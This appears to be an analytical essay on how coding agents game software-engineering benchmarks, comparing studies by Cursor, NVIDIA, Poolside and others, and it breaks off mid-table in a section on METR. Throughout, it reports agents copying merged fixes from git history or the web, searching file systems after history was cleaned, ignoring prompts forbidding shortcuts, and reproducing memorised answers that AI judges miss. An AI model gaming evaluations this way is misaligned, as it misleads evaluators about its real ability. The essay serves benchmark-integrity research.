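In Gui's experiment, f was zero by design. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, with the network blocked and the later history removed. Nearly all the models still tried to recover the answer on some tasks, and several also searched the rest of the file system. If Gui had compared scores before and after cleaning the history again, the scores would not have changed, even though the trajectories contained many such attempts.

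Alibaba's Qwen team saw something similar on a larger scale. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that Qwen-Turbo searched the repository history in 21% of its runs on training tasks, even though the team had removed the later commits. Those runs passed 56.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs. As with SWE-Master, the lower rate could mean that searching wasted effort or that the model searched on harder tasks.

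GPT-5.4 shows the effect of s. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, it passed 5.33% of tasks after opening the fix, but its loss was only 3.32 points. These figures suggest that it could have solved more than a third of those tasks without help. The true share may be higher, because some of the loss may come from fixes it read with other commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might be an even clearer example, since it passed 0.90% of tasks this way and lost 0.05 points, but figures that small could easily be noise.

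These explanations lead to different expectations about how a model will behave under other conditions. A model that doesn't look for the answer may start looking after a change of prompt, as Qwen3.6 27B did. One that looks but doesn't find it may find it on a less carefully cleaned image or after more training. A model that copies fixes it didn't need may have a much larger gap on a harder benchmark, where it needs them.

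Two scores are not enough to tell them apart. To estimate a and f, a team has to record for each run whether the agent looked for the fix, whether the fix appeared in the output it received, and whether the run passed. To estimate s, the team needs results for the same tasks with the leak closed, preferably averaged over several runs to reduce the effect of luck on individual tasks. Running the model with explicit Git instructions on both leaky and cleaned images would show what it could do with the leak if it tried.

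*The Verification Horizon* reports some of these quantities. Before the Qwen team added a monitor that penalised shortcuts during training, Qwen-Turbo showed shortcut-seeking in 51.49% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified. In 41.35% of all runs it showed shortcut-seeking and passed, and in another 36.49% it passed without it, for a total score of 77.84%. That makes a about 0.51 and f about 0.80. The team didn't retest that version of the model with the shortcuts closed, so s is unknown. By the formula, the shortcuts could have contributed between 0 and 41 points.

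## Cursor: the same models in a standard and a sealed test

In mid-2026, Cursor retested the model it had audited with the shortcuts closed, which the Qwen-Turbo audit had not done. Jain counted how often Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, retrieved the known fix on SWE-bench Pro, then reran the benchmark with access to the history and most of the internet blocked. The model had scored 87.1% in the ordinary test. That score falls to about 32% if the retrieved fixes are counted as failures, but the model still scored 73% with the shortcuts closed.

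### The sealed harness and the auditor

In the standard harness, agents could use the internet, and Cursor's images still contained later commits. The strict harness deletes the project's Git records before the agent starts and creates a new repository with a single commit containing only the old code. It restores the original history only for scoring, so that the tests run as usual. It also blocks all network traffic except requests to an approved list of package registries, which agents may need to install software. Jain describes this as a best-effort control, and agents might still find the fix through the registries.

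The auditor, another AI agent, read 731 Opus 4.8 trajectories, the same number as the benchmark's public tasks. It saw the bug report and the full log but not whether the run had passed, so it couldn't treat success on a hard bug as a sign of copying. It found that in 57% of the trajectories, Opus had found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In another 9%, Opus had taken the fix from the Git history. For a bug in Druid, a database, Opus requested a list of the files changed by the merged pull request from GitHub, and the response also included the changes.

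Sometimes the image itself revealed that a fix existed. One task concerns a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The image included an installed copy of jq that was newer than the fix, so when the agent tried to reproduce the bug with that copy, the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and started looking for the solution. The strict harness would hinder that search but would leave the newer copy in place.

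### Why 32% and 73% can both be right

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in the strict harness, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These drops equal about 103 and 151 of the 731 tasks. They are too large to be due to luck, since a net loss of 103 tasks would be significant by McNemar's test even if all 731 outcomes had changed. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, although *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* measured a drop of almost seven points for it.

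The audit found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. Its score of 87.1% means about 637 passes, and 63% of those is 401. Counting those 401 as failures leaves 236 passes, a score of 32%.

The sealed score is more than twice the hacks-as-failures score, probably because, as in the *Arctic-SWE* audit, the model could have solved many of the bugs whose fixes it copied. The hacks-as-failures score counts every copied fix as a failure, even though copying a fix doesn't show whether the model could have written one.

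We can estimate how many of the copied fixes the model needed if we assume that every task it solved without copying in the open test passed again in the sealed test, and that every task it failed in the open test failed again.

| Result in the open test | Tasks | Passes in the sealed test, on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without retrieving the fix | 236 | 236 |
| Passed after retrieving the fix | 401 | 298 |
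| Failed | 94 | 0 |
| Total | 731 | 534 |

The model passed about 534 tasks in the sealed test, so 298 of those passes must have come from the 401 tasks with copied fixes. On these assumptions, it could solve 74% of those bugs unaided and needed the answer for the other 26%.

Neither assumption will hold exactly, because results vary from run to run. The model must have solved more of the copied tasks by itself if some of the honest passes failed the second time, and fewer if some of the earlier failures passed. Even if all 94 earlier failures had passed, it must still have solved at least 204 of the 401 copied tasks, just over half. This lower limit assumes only that the auditor's labels are right and that the audited trajectories are the ones behind the 87.1% score.

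A direct count for another model gives a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, reports that a leading model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%). The paper also cites a separate clean-up of the benchmark in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes. If 15 of Opus 4.8's failures also became passes, the estimate for its copied tasks would be 71% instead of 74%.

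The two corrected scores could be wrong for different reasons. The 32% depends on the auditor, and Jain doesn't report checking its labels against human judgement. If one in ten of the flagged successes was legitimate, the score would be 38%. The 73% doesn't depend on judging what counts as copying, but the strict harness also blocks legitimate help, such as earlier commits and online documentation. Opus 4.6's score fell only slightly, which suggests that the harness itself breaks few legitimate runs, though the effect might be larger for a newer model that reads more documentation.

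Some of the 103 lost tasks may also be poor measures of skill. When Dan and colleagues reviewed the benchmark, they found 141 tasks whose main defect was that the tests required something the instructions never mentioned. In one, for the security scanner Vuls, the tests required an application to be listed as "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions wrote "Sample.app". None of the set-ups the team tried passed this task until engineers corrected the instructions. An agent that has read the fix can get such details right, while others have to guess. Sealing the original benchmark therefore lowers the score partly because it removes the only reliable way to pass the unfair tasks.

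Some teams combine the two remedies in a single score. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web retrieval for all agents, even though this stops them from opening the links and images in some bug reports. The team also blocks `git log` and `git show` for agents whose settings allow it. For other agents, it searches the trajectories afterwards and fails any successful run that used either command. An agent with the commands blocked can still solve the bug another way, but an agent without the block fails the task for using them, even if the output didn't help. Scores from the two groups are therefore not strictly comparable.

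### How the rankings moved

Jain gives both scores for 18 configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. The ranks for the strict harness come from sorting its scores.

| Configuration | Standard | Rank | Strict | Rank | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 1 | 82.03% | 1 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 88.86% | 2 | 80.67% | 2 | 8.2 |
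| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 3 | 80.47% | 3 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.7 (xhigh) | 83.74% | 4 | 78.60% | 5 | 5.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09% | 5 | 79.26% | 4 | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.8 (medium) | 81.87% | 6 | 77.84% | 6 | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.7 (high) | 81.42% | 7 | 77.75% | 7 | 3.7 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.51% | 8 | 74.36% | 14 | 5.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 9 | 71.60% | 18 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 10 | 75.20% | 11 | 3.8 |
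| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 11 | 74.40% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.7 (medium) | 77.33% | 12 | 75.72% | 9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 77.30% | 13 | 74.70% | 12 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 76.80% | 14 | 73.30% | 16 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 15 | 76.06% | 8 | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.6 (high) | 76.11% | 16 | 75.22% | 10 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.7 (low) | 75.89% | 17 | 72.64% | 17 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.30% | 18 | 74.20% | 15 | 1.1 |

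The same seven configurations lead in both harnesses, and only the fourth and fifth change places. Below them, the order shifts a lot. Opus 4.6 (max) rises from 15th in the standard harness to 8th in the sealed one, and Composer 2.5 drops from 9th to last. The standard scores from 8th to 18th place lie within about four points of each other, but the gaps between those configurations' standard and sealed scores range from 0.3 to 7.5 points, so a configuration's place depended heavily on how much the standard harness had raised its score.

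The exact ranks are uncertain because one point is only three tasks on this benchmark, Composer finishes one point behind the next configuration, and Jain gives no margins of error. But a small test by another company found a similar drop for Composer. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* reports that Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents, tested 38 configurations on ten pull requests from its own code. In 49 of 339 attempts, the agent had retrieved the original solution. After the company blocked the routes to those solutions and reran the test, Composer 2.5 fell from 8th to 16th and Grok 4.5 fell from 1st to 8th.

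The apparent progress from one model to the next is also smaller in the sealed test. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one. Its lead over Opus 4.7 falls from 6.4 points to 1.6. These comparisons are the best support for the title of Jain's post, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

Extra effort also adds fewer points in the strict harness. Raising GPT-5.5 from medium to xhigh adds 2.5 points in the standard harness and 0.2 in the strict one. Raising Opus 4.8 from low to max adds nearly twelve points in the standard harness and still adds almost eight in the strict one. A model that works longer on a bug has more time to find the published fix as well as more time to think.

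### What the gaps depend on

Part of Cursor's gap comes from its use of images from before the SWE-bench repair. The size of that part is unknown because the strict harness blocked access to the git history and the web at the same time. The auditor's figures of 57% and 9% can't be used to calculate it either, because an agent that finds the history empty can turn to the web.

When Zheng and colleagues closed only the history on the same benchmark, Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, more than it lost at any effort setting when Cursor closed both routes. All else equal, closing two routes should have lowered the score at least as much as closing one. The teams used different harnesses and prompts, so a gap measured in one set-up may not apply to another. Jain also notes that the gaps depend on the prompt, and that the model tried to hack more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

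Cursor's standard scores may not be typical of published ones either. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Anthropic's own score for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro as 69.2%, which is 18 points below Cursor's standard score and slightly below its sealed one. jc-aiwiki lists Anthropic's Multilingual scores as 84.4% for Opus 4.8 and 80.5% for Opus 4.7, both closer to Cursor's sealed scores than to its standard ones. Anthropic may have given the model less access to the fixes, or its harness may have been less effective. Cursor's result therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.8 is 14 points too high.

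Jain concludes that newer, more capable models hack far more often than older ones. The three Claude versions fit this, but Jain acknowledges that the GPT models don't show the same rise. It is also unclear whether the trend continues. When Dan and colleagues ran the newer Claude Opus 5 with the network open, only 32 of its 642 runs (5%) contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 downloaded the project being repaired. Opus 4.8 copied a fix from the web in 57% of runs, although the set-ups were different.

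Cursor also has a commercial interest. It sells Composer 2.5, and the post recommends CursorBench, its own benchmark. Cursor's product page lists Composer at 63.2% on CursorBench, ahead of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their default settings and less than two points behind their best scores. Composer came last in the sealed Multilingual test. Outsiders can't rerun CursorBench to find out why the results differ, because it draws on non-public code.

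On the other hand, the study's results are unfavorable to Composer, which had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. Jain writes that Cursor doesn't regard the model's standard score there as reliable. On Multilingual, GPT-5.5 beats Composer in the strict harness at all three effort settings, whereas the product page shows Composer ahead by 79.8% to 77.8%.

### Poolside's attempt to close the routes one by one

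Cursor could cut off nearly the whole internet because its agents needed little more than package registries. Blocking shortcuts was harder for Poolside. Its model, Laguna M.1, rose 20 points on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. That rise led the company to the leftover commits in the benchmark. Adams and colleagues removed those commits, then found that agents were looking for the same fixes on GitHub. In one run on SWE-bench Verified, the agent tried to download Django's repository to search the project's later history.

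Blocking GitHub was awkward because the harness needed the site to install software, both when it set up the agent and when it ran the tests. Agents also had legitimate reasons to visit, such as reading the source code of a library that the project used. The block still worked well for the SWE-bench benchmarks, though some agents then looked elsewhere on the web.

Abadji, Abdin and colleagues report in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that Poolside's Laguna M.1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over four runs on images without the later commits. This is much lower than the roughly 64% that prompted concern. They also had an AI judge look for cheating in the final runs, reviewed the results by hand, and found no significant amount. The 15-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of the leak, because the 64% came from a version of the model that was still in training.

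Some benchmarks need web access. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, requires the agent to download a video of the text game Zork and extract the player's moves. GPT-5.4 instead searched a speedrunning site for a list of the moves. Adams and colleagues count this as looking for the reference solution, but the task would have been impossible without internet access.

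Adams and colleagues found another case harder to judge. In a task about path tracing, which renders images by simulating light, an agent searched for similar problems and found the code of smallpt, a small path tracer, on its author's website. Smallpt had inspired the task but wasn't the answer. The researchers decline to call this cheating outright because relating a new problem to a solved one is a basic engineering skill. Scoring hacks as failures requires a ruling on every case like this. Sealing the test avoids those rulings, but it blocks useful searches as well as copying.

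### Whether a sealed test measures the wrong job

Programmers often search the web. *BeyondSWE* (2026) notes that coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code increasingly include web search, and it tests agents on tasks that require outside knowledge. Adams and colleagues call searching for context "a vital agent capability" and argue that a test without it would be less like what users experience.

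Two months later, Poolside reported in *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) that an AI judge had flagged more than half of that model's trajectories on the SWE-bench benchmarks during training. Staff who read the flagged trajectories found that the model had come across the original pull request while doing research and applied the fix. Poolside considers this good behaviour in practice, since a coding agent should be able to use solutions it finds online, but concedes that it makes the benchmark results harder to interpret. The company kept internet access on and told the model not to use such solutions, which generally brought the rate below 2%.

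The objection is convincing for web search in general but weaker for the searches that Cursor's auditor flagged. A programmer facing a new bug can read documentation, similar bug reports and the source code of other projects, but can't look up the merged fix because nobody has written it yet. An open test on an old bug therefore gives the model help that it usually wouldn't have in real work. One exception is backporting, in which a maintainer copies a fix from a newer release into an older one that people still use. Finding the right commit is most of the work in backporting, so a company that wants an agent for it might reasonably care more about the 87.1% than the 73.0%.

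A test can also block the answer without blocking everything else. Superconductor deleted only the later Git history and blocked only GitHub on the network. That worked because the tasks came from the company's own code, whose fixes were unlikely to be anywhere else. The fixes for SWE-bench tasks have spread to mirrors, archives and package registries, so the same approach would leave many of them accessible.

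Jain advises deciding what behaviour to measure, designing the harness for it, and describing the set-up alongside the score. Jain doesn't argue that every test should cut off the web or the history, and wide access is part of the task when a test is meant to show how well an agent uses everything around a codebase. The better argument for private benchmarks like CursorBench is that if nobody has published the fix, agents can keep their normal tools without being able to look it up.

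## NVIDIA: separating the prompt from network access

The results from Cursor's strict harness don't show whether telling models not to use the known fixes would have worked as well as blocking them. In September 2026, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA tested this in *Shortcutting the Fix*. They ran three open-weight models with the network on and off, and with and without an instruction to work out the solution independently. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, called DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen below.

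The team used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual and the 113 tasks of DeepSWE. Each model attempted every task three times in each of the four conditions. Zheng and colleagues had found that the Multilingual images leaked later commits and tags. The team removed such commits and tags from its images before all the runs, so an agent looking for a fix to copy had to get it from the web.

The standard prompt neither allows nor forbids looking for existing solutions. The added instruction tells the agent to write an original solution from the current state of the repository. It forbids downloading the project, reading its pull requests, looking at commits outside the current branch, searching the disk for newer code, and reproducing the project's later code from memory. It also warns that the team will discard even correct work from any agent that seeks outside help.

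### Attempts, successes and resolved tasks

Ludwig and colleagues sort shortcuts into four categories. "Upstream" means getting the project's own code, issues or pull requests from the internet. "Local Git" means searching the Git history on the disk for later commits. "Memory" means writing code that the model recalls from training, although thinking about what the real fix might be doesn't count. "Other" covers everything else, such as searching the disk for a newer copy of the software.

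For each category, the study records whether the agent tried the shortcut and whether the shortcut worked. If the agent tries to download the project and gets a network error, that counts as an attempt. The shortcut succeeds if the agent obtains information that plausibly helps with the task, even if its code later fails the tests. A run counts as resolved with a shortcut only if the shortcut succeeded and the code passed the tests.

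Three AI judges read the full log of every run, and the majority decides. If one judge finds a success, another only an attempt and the third nothing, the run counts as an attempt. The judges are the same three models that the study tests. Under their strict instructions, looking up the project's later code counts as cheating even if the agent does it only to check its own solution. Listing all commits with `git log --all` counts as an attempt. Gui treats it as routine work, so the two studies' attempt rates aren't comparable.

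### What each change did to the scores

In the table below, Pass@1 is the average resolve rate over the three runs, and Pass@3 is the share of tasks that the model resolved at least once. The last three columns show percentages of all runs on SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Model | Prompt | Network | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Attempted | Succeeded | Resolved with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
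| DeepSeek | Standard | On | 80.6 | 88.3 | 60.7 | 43.8 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek | Standard | Off | 71.2 | 78.0 | 58.7 | 25.2 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek | Instructed | On | 73.4 | 79.7 | 14.2 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek | Instructed | Off | 73.1 | 79.7 | 13.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| GLM | Standard | On | 87.7 | 92.0 | 84.7 | 71.2 | 63.9 |
| GLM | Standard | Off | 75.1 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 23.9 | 18.6 |
| GLM | Instructed | On | 75.3 | 79.3 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
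| GLM | Instructed | Off | 75.0 | 79.7 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen | Standard | On | 89.6 | 94.0 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen | Standard | Off | 76.9 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 34.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen | Instructed | On | 76.9 | 80.7 | 13.8 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | Instructed | Off | 79.0 | 82.7 | 13.2 | 8.7 | 6.6 |

With the standard prompt, turning off the network lowered Pass@1 by 9.4 points for DeepSeek, 12.6 for GLM and 12.7 for Qwen. Adding the instruction and leaving the network on lowered it by nearly as much (7.2, 12.4 and 12.7 points). Making both changes didn't lower the scores further, so they probably removed the same help, which was mostly fixes from the web. With the network on, the judges found that agents had tried to get the project's code online in 30% to 68% of standard runs, but in at most 0.2% of instructed ones.

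The losses are also much smaller than the share of runs that passed with a shortcut. Qwen passed with a shortcut in 72.1% of its runs, but the instruction lowered its score by only 12.7 points. Dividing 12.7 by 72.1 suggests that Qwen needed the shortcut in about 18% of those passes. The same calculation gives 19% for GLM and 20% for DeepSeek, a little below the 26% estimated for Opus 4.8 from Cursor's figures.

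Turning off the network changed the agents' attempt rates by two points or less. The judges still recorded attempts to reach the project online in 25% to 66% of runs, but all of these attempts failed. The agents also searched more in other places. Qwen's attempts to search the local history rose from 19.8% to 38.7% of runs, and attempts in the "other" category rose from 33.9% to 54.8%. The history searches found nothing because the team had removed the later commits.

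With the network off, memory was almost the only shortcut left. The judges found that recalled code had helped in 25.2% of DeepSeek's runs, 23.4% of GLM's and 33.9% of Qwen's, up from between 13% and 21% with the network on. As a result, the models still resolved 15.2% to 26.3% of their runs with a shortcut, although they had neither the web nor the later history. Sealed runs are not "hack-free" by this study's definition, which counts recall as a shortcut. If recall is considered legitimate, the term is almost accurate, because other shortcuts succeeded in at most 0.3% of sealed runs.

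### A ranking that turns upside down

The first two rows of this table give the leak-open and hacks-as-failures scores on SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Score | DeepSeek | GLM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, network on | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| The same runs, hacks as failures | 44.9% | 23.8% | 17.5% |
| Standard prompt, network off | 71.2% | 75.1% | 76.9% |
| Instructed, network on | 73.4% | 75.3% | 76.9% |

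Qwen scores highest when the leak is open and by far the lowest when hacks count as failures. Counting hacks as failures also moves DeepSeek from last place to first. But the models returned to their original order when the team turned off the network or added the instruction.

The hacks-as-failures score shows how often a model resolved a task without a detected shortcut when nothing stopped it from taking one. That depends on habit as well as skill. An excellent programmer who always looked up the answer first would score zero. Qwen's score is so low mainly because the judges found no successful shortcut in only 20.8% of its runs. It passed 84% of those, compared with 83% for GLM and 80% for DeepSeek, which is the original order again. (These percentages aren't a fair test of skill either, because the agents may have left the easier tasks to their own efforts.)

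A company that worries about copied code, perhaps because of software licences, might want to know which model copies least when unrestricted. The second row helps show this, but the share of runs with a successful shortcut is a more direct measure. The instructed runs are a much better guide to which model is best at fixing bugs without looking up the answer. In those runs, Qwen scores 3.5 points higher than DeepSeek, a larger gap than chance is likely to produce on these tasks. GLM is less than two points from each, so its rank is less certain.

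### A benchmark with no published answers

DeepSWE, a benchmark that the data company Datacurve released in 2026, is a useful comparison. According to Epoch AI, its tasks were written from scratch for 91 active open-source projects, and the solutions were never submitted to those projects. An agent with web access therefore won't find the fix by downloading a project's newest version.

| Model | Standard, network on | Standard, network off | Instructed, network on | Instructed, network off |
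|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 44.8% |
| GLM | 65.5% | 64.0% | 59.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen | 62.2% | 57.8% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

The agents searched here too. With the standard prompt and the network on, the judges recorded shortcut attempts in 89.1% of DeepSeek's runs, 74.6% of Qwen's and 55.5% of GLM's, but the models used a shortcut to resolve only 3.2% to 7.7% of runs.

Turning off the network lowered the models' scores on the DeepSWE benchmark by 1.5 to 4.4 points, much less than on Multilingual. This helps rule out another explanation for the larger drops on Multilingual, that the agents missed online documentation. Documentation is at least as useful on DeepSWE, where the tasks are longer, so if losing it were the main problem, DeepSWE scores should have fallen at least as far.

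Ludwig and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the stable scores prove that preventing shortcuts doesn't impair real ability. With 113 tasks, chance can easily move a score by about five points between conditions, and GLM lost 5.6 points when the team added the instruction with the network on. DeepSeek's Pass@3 also fell from 75.2% to 62.8% when the team turned the network off, then recovered to 71.7% with the instruction. This may be chance, or the agent may have wasted effort on the blocked network when the prompt didn't tell it to stop trying.

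### Whether remembering the fix is cheating

Whether a sealed run counts as clean depends mainly on whether recalled code counts as a shortcut. Ludwig and colleagues say it does, while Gui considers recall legitimate because the model has the knowledge before the run begins.

Gui has a good case if the question is about conduct. A programmer who remembers how a project solved a problem would normally use that knowledge, and nobody would call it cheating. A model also probably can't reliably distinguish code it remembers from code it has worked out, so it may be unable to follow a ban on recall.

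But a score can mislead even if the model has done nothing wrong. The SWE-bench tasks are supposed to show how well a model will handle new bugs, whose fixes it can't remember. To measure how much familiarity helps, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. The scores of the four models tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming lowered them the most of any single change. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguises didn't lower the scores, although the agents needed more steps. The disguises therefore don't seem to make the tasks much harder in themselves, which suggests that the models had been getting help from recognising the projects.

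That loss is about as large as the one from blocking web access in the NVIDIA experiment, although the models and tasks differ. Sealing a test does not address it, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge about their own locked version of SWE-bench Pro.

Recall is also very hard to detect in a log. In a case from *Permission Denied* (2026), an agent had to download a dataset and count its tokens, the units into which language models divide text. The download failed and the agent never counted them, but it submitted the right number, 79586, and passed. The authors think memorisation is a likely explanation but say the log can't show where the number came from.

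The NVIDIA judges have to rely on what a model writes in its reasoning, for example that it has seen a certain file before, so they will probably miss a model that reproduces the file without comment. This makes one result hard to interpret. With the network off, the instruction cut Qwen's successful uses of memory from 33.9% of runs to 8.7%, yet its score rose by two points. Qwen may have been able to solve those tasks without the recalled code, or it may have kept using what it remembered and stopped mentioning it. Running the instructed models on disguised repositories would help distinguish these explanations, since the disguise should barely lower the score of a model that no longer relied on memory.

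The dispute matters less if a paper reports recall separately, as Ludwig and colleagues do in their appendix, because readers who think recall is honest can then leave it out.

### How far to trust the judges

To check the judges, two authors read 400 of Qwen's Multilingual runs, 100 from each condition. They agreed with the panel on 87.8% of runs about whether the agent had attempted a shortcut and on 82.3% about whether one had succeeded. Agreement on successes varied a lot between conditions.

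| Prompt | Network | Successes found by humans | Successes found by judges | Found by both | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | On | 88 | 91 | 86 | 93% |
| Standard | Off | 24 | 30 | 12 | 70% |
| Instructed | On | 33 | 10 | 10 | 77% |
| Instructed | Off | 11 | 6 | 3 | 89% |

The judges do well when an agent downloads the fix, because the command and its output are in the log. They do badly in the sealed runs with the standard prompt, where nearly all the successes involve memory. In 100 of those runs, the judges and the humans found about the same number of successes, but only 12 were in the same runs. Always answering "no success" would have matched the humans on 76 of the 100 runs, more than the judges did. The finding that models resolved 15.2% to 26.3% of sealed runs with a shortcut is therefore a rough estimate, and the labels on individual runs are unreliable.

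The third row raises a different problem, because the judges missed 23 of the 33 successful shortcuts that the humans found in the 100 instructed runs with the network on. By the human count, the instruction reduced Qwen's successful shortcuts from 88 runs to 33, a big improvement but far from the near-elimination that Ludwig and colleagues report. The human labels are open to doubt too, because each author read half of the tasks and nobody knows how often the two would have agreed. They also prioritized tasks whose labels differed between conditions, which may have made the sample unusually difficult.

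*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents doing machine-learning tasks, found no significant leniency by a Claude judge or a GPT judge towards agents from its own model family. This is reassuring about NVIDIA's use of the tested models as judges, although the NVIDIA judges are different models. The two *BAITBENCH* judges agreed on 93.6% of runs overall, but much less on the one task in which the data contained no real pattern to learn, where one judge found hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

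AI judges also have difficulty with long logs. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI judges with the majority view of three human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed well with the humans about specific events, such as which files an agent had read, but had more trouble deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did. Adams and colleagues, drawing on their work at Poolside, also point out that judges given a list of known hacks can catch only the hacks on the list. The "other" category in the NVIDIA study is meant to get around that limit, and it depends on the judges noticing tricks that nobody has described to them.

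### How well instructions work

An instruction is easy to add, and it lets agents keep using the web for legitimate purposes. It also defines what counts as cheating. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the SWE-bench Pro prompt that banned copying solutions, and argued that this made it fair to penalise an agent that copied one anyway. In early tests on a version of their model that was especially prone to hacking, the sentence reduced the hacking but didn't end it.

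Results elsewhere vary widely:

| Study | Agents tested | Effect of telling them not to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and colleagues | 3 models on SWE-bench Multilingual, network on | Attempts fell from 61–90% of runs to 10–14% |
| Prasad and colleagues | 7 agents on machine-learning tasks | Hacking fell from 60.2% of runs to 54.0% |

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on games with three levels of instruction, from the plain rules to an explicit ban on hacking. Every model hacked less as the instructions became stricter, but none stopped completely. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), six of eight models still did some reward hacking when given two sentences telling them to avoid it and to leave a task unfinished if necessary. A formal policy document reduced the hacking further.

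The rule's effect in *BAITBENCH* varied widely between models. It lowered GPT-5.4's hacking rate by 24.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8.3 points more often with the rule than without it. Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main problem, since six of the seven agents usually showed in their logs that they recognised the shortcut or doubted their method. Hacking occurred in 56% of runs whether or not agents were asked to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it.

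The NVIDIA instruction may have worked better because it bans specific actions, such as downloading the project, that an agent can easily recognise and avoid. In *BAITBENCH*, the shortcut is in the data. For instance, records from the same user appear in both the practice data and the public test, so an agent can look up part of the answer instead of predicting it. The *BAITBENCH* prompt warned against this but also asked for the best possible score on that test, and an agent has to decide where legitimate modelling ends. The NVIDIA instruction's threat to discard the work may also have mattered. Ludwig and colleagues tested only the complete instruction, so they can't tell which part had the effect.

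Models differ in how reliably they follow instructions, so a score obtained by banning shortcuts in the prompt measures obedience as well as skill. If two models are equally good at fixing bugs and one ignores the ban, that one will probably score higher. Ludwig and colleagues therefore recommend using instructions in addition to a sealed environment, not instead of one.

Their design also makes it possible to check whether agents obey their instructions without using a judge. If an instructed agent is still taking fixes from the web, it should score higher with the network on than off. On Multilingual, DeepSeek and GLM each scored 0.3 points higher with the network on, and Qwen scored 2.1 points lower. Whatever the human readers saw in Qwen's 33 instructed runs doesn't seem to have raised its score. This check can't detect remembered fixes, because the model has access to them whether the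 network is on or off.

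## METR and GSO: counting detected hacks as failures, successes or missing data

An evaluator who finds cheating in finished runs can close the shortcut and repeat the test, as Cursor and NVIDIA did. Otherwise, the evaluator must count the affected runs as failures, count them as successes or discard them. METR, a research non-profit, tried all three on an OpenAI model in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The results ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

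### What the hours measure

These figures are estimates of the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the model spends. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model makes six attempts at each task.

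METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of success. The number α sets the height of the curve, and β sets how steeply the chance falls each time the task length doubles. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

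METR normally counts cheating as failure when it calculates its published time horizons. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

For its own tasks, METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the ReAct harness, but doesn't give the rate.

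| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
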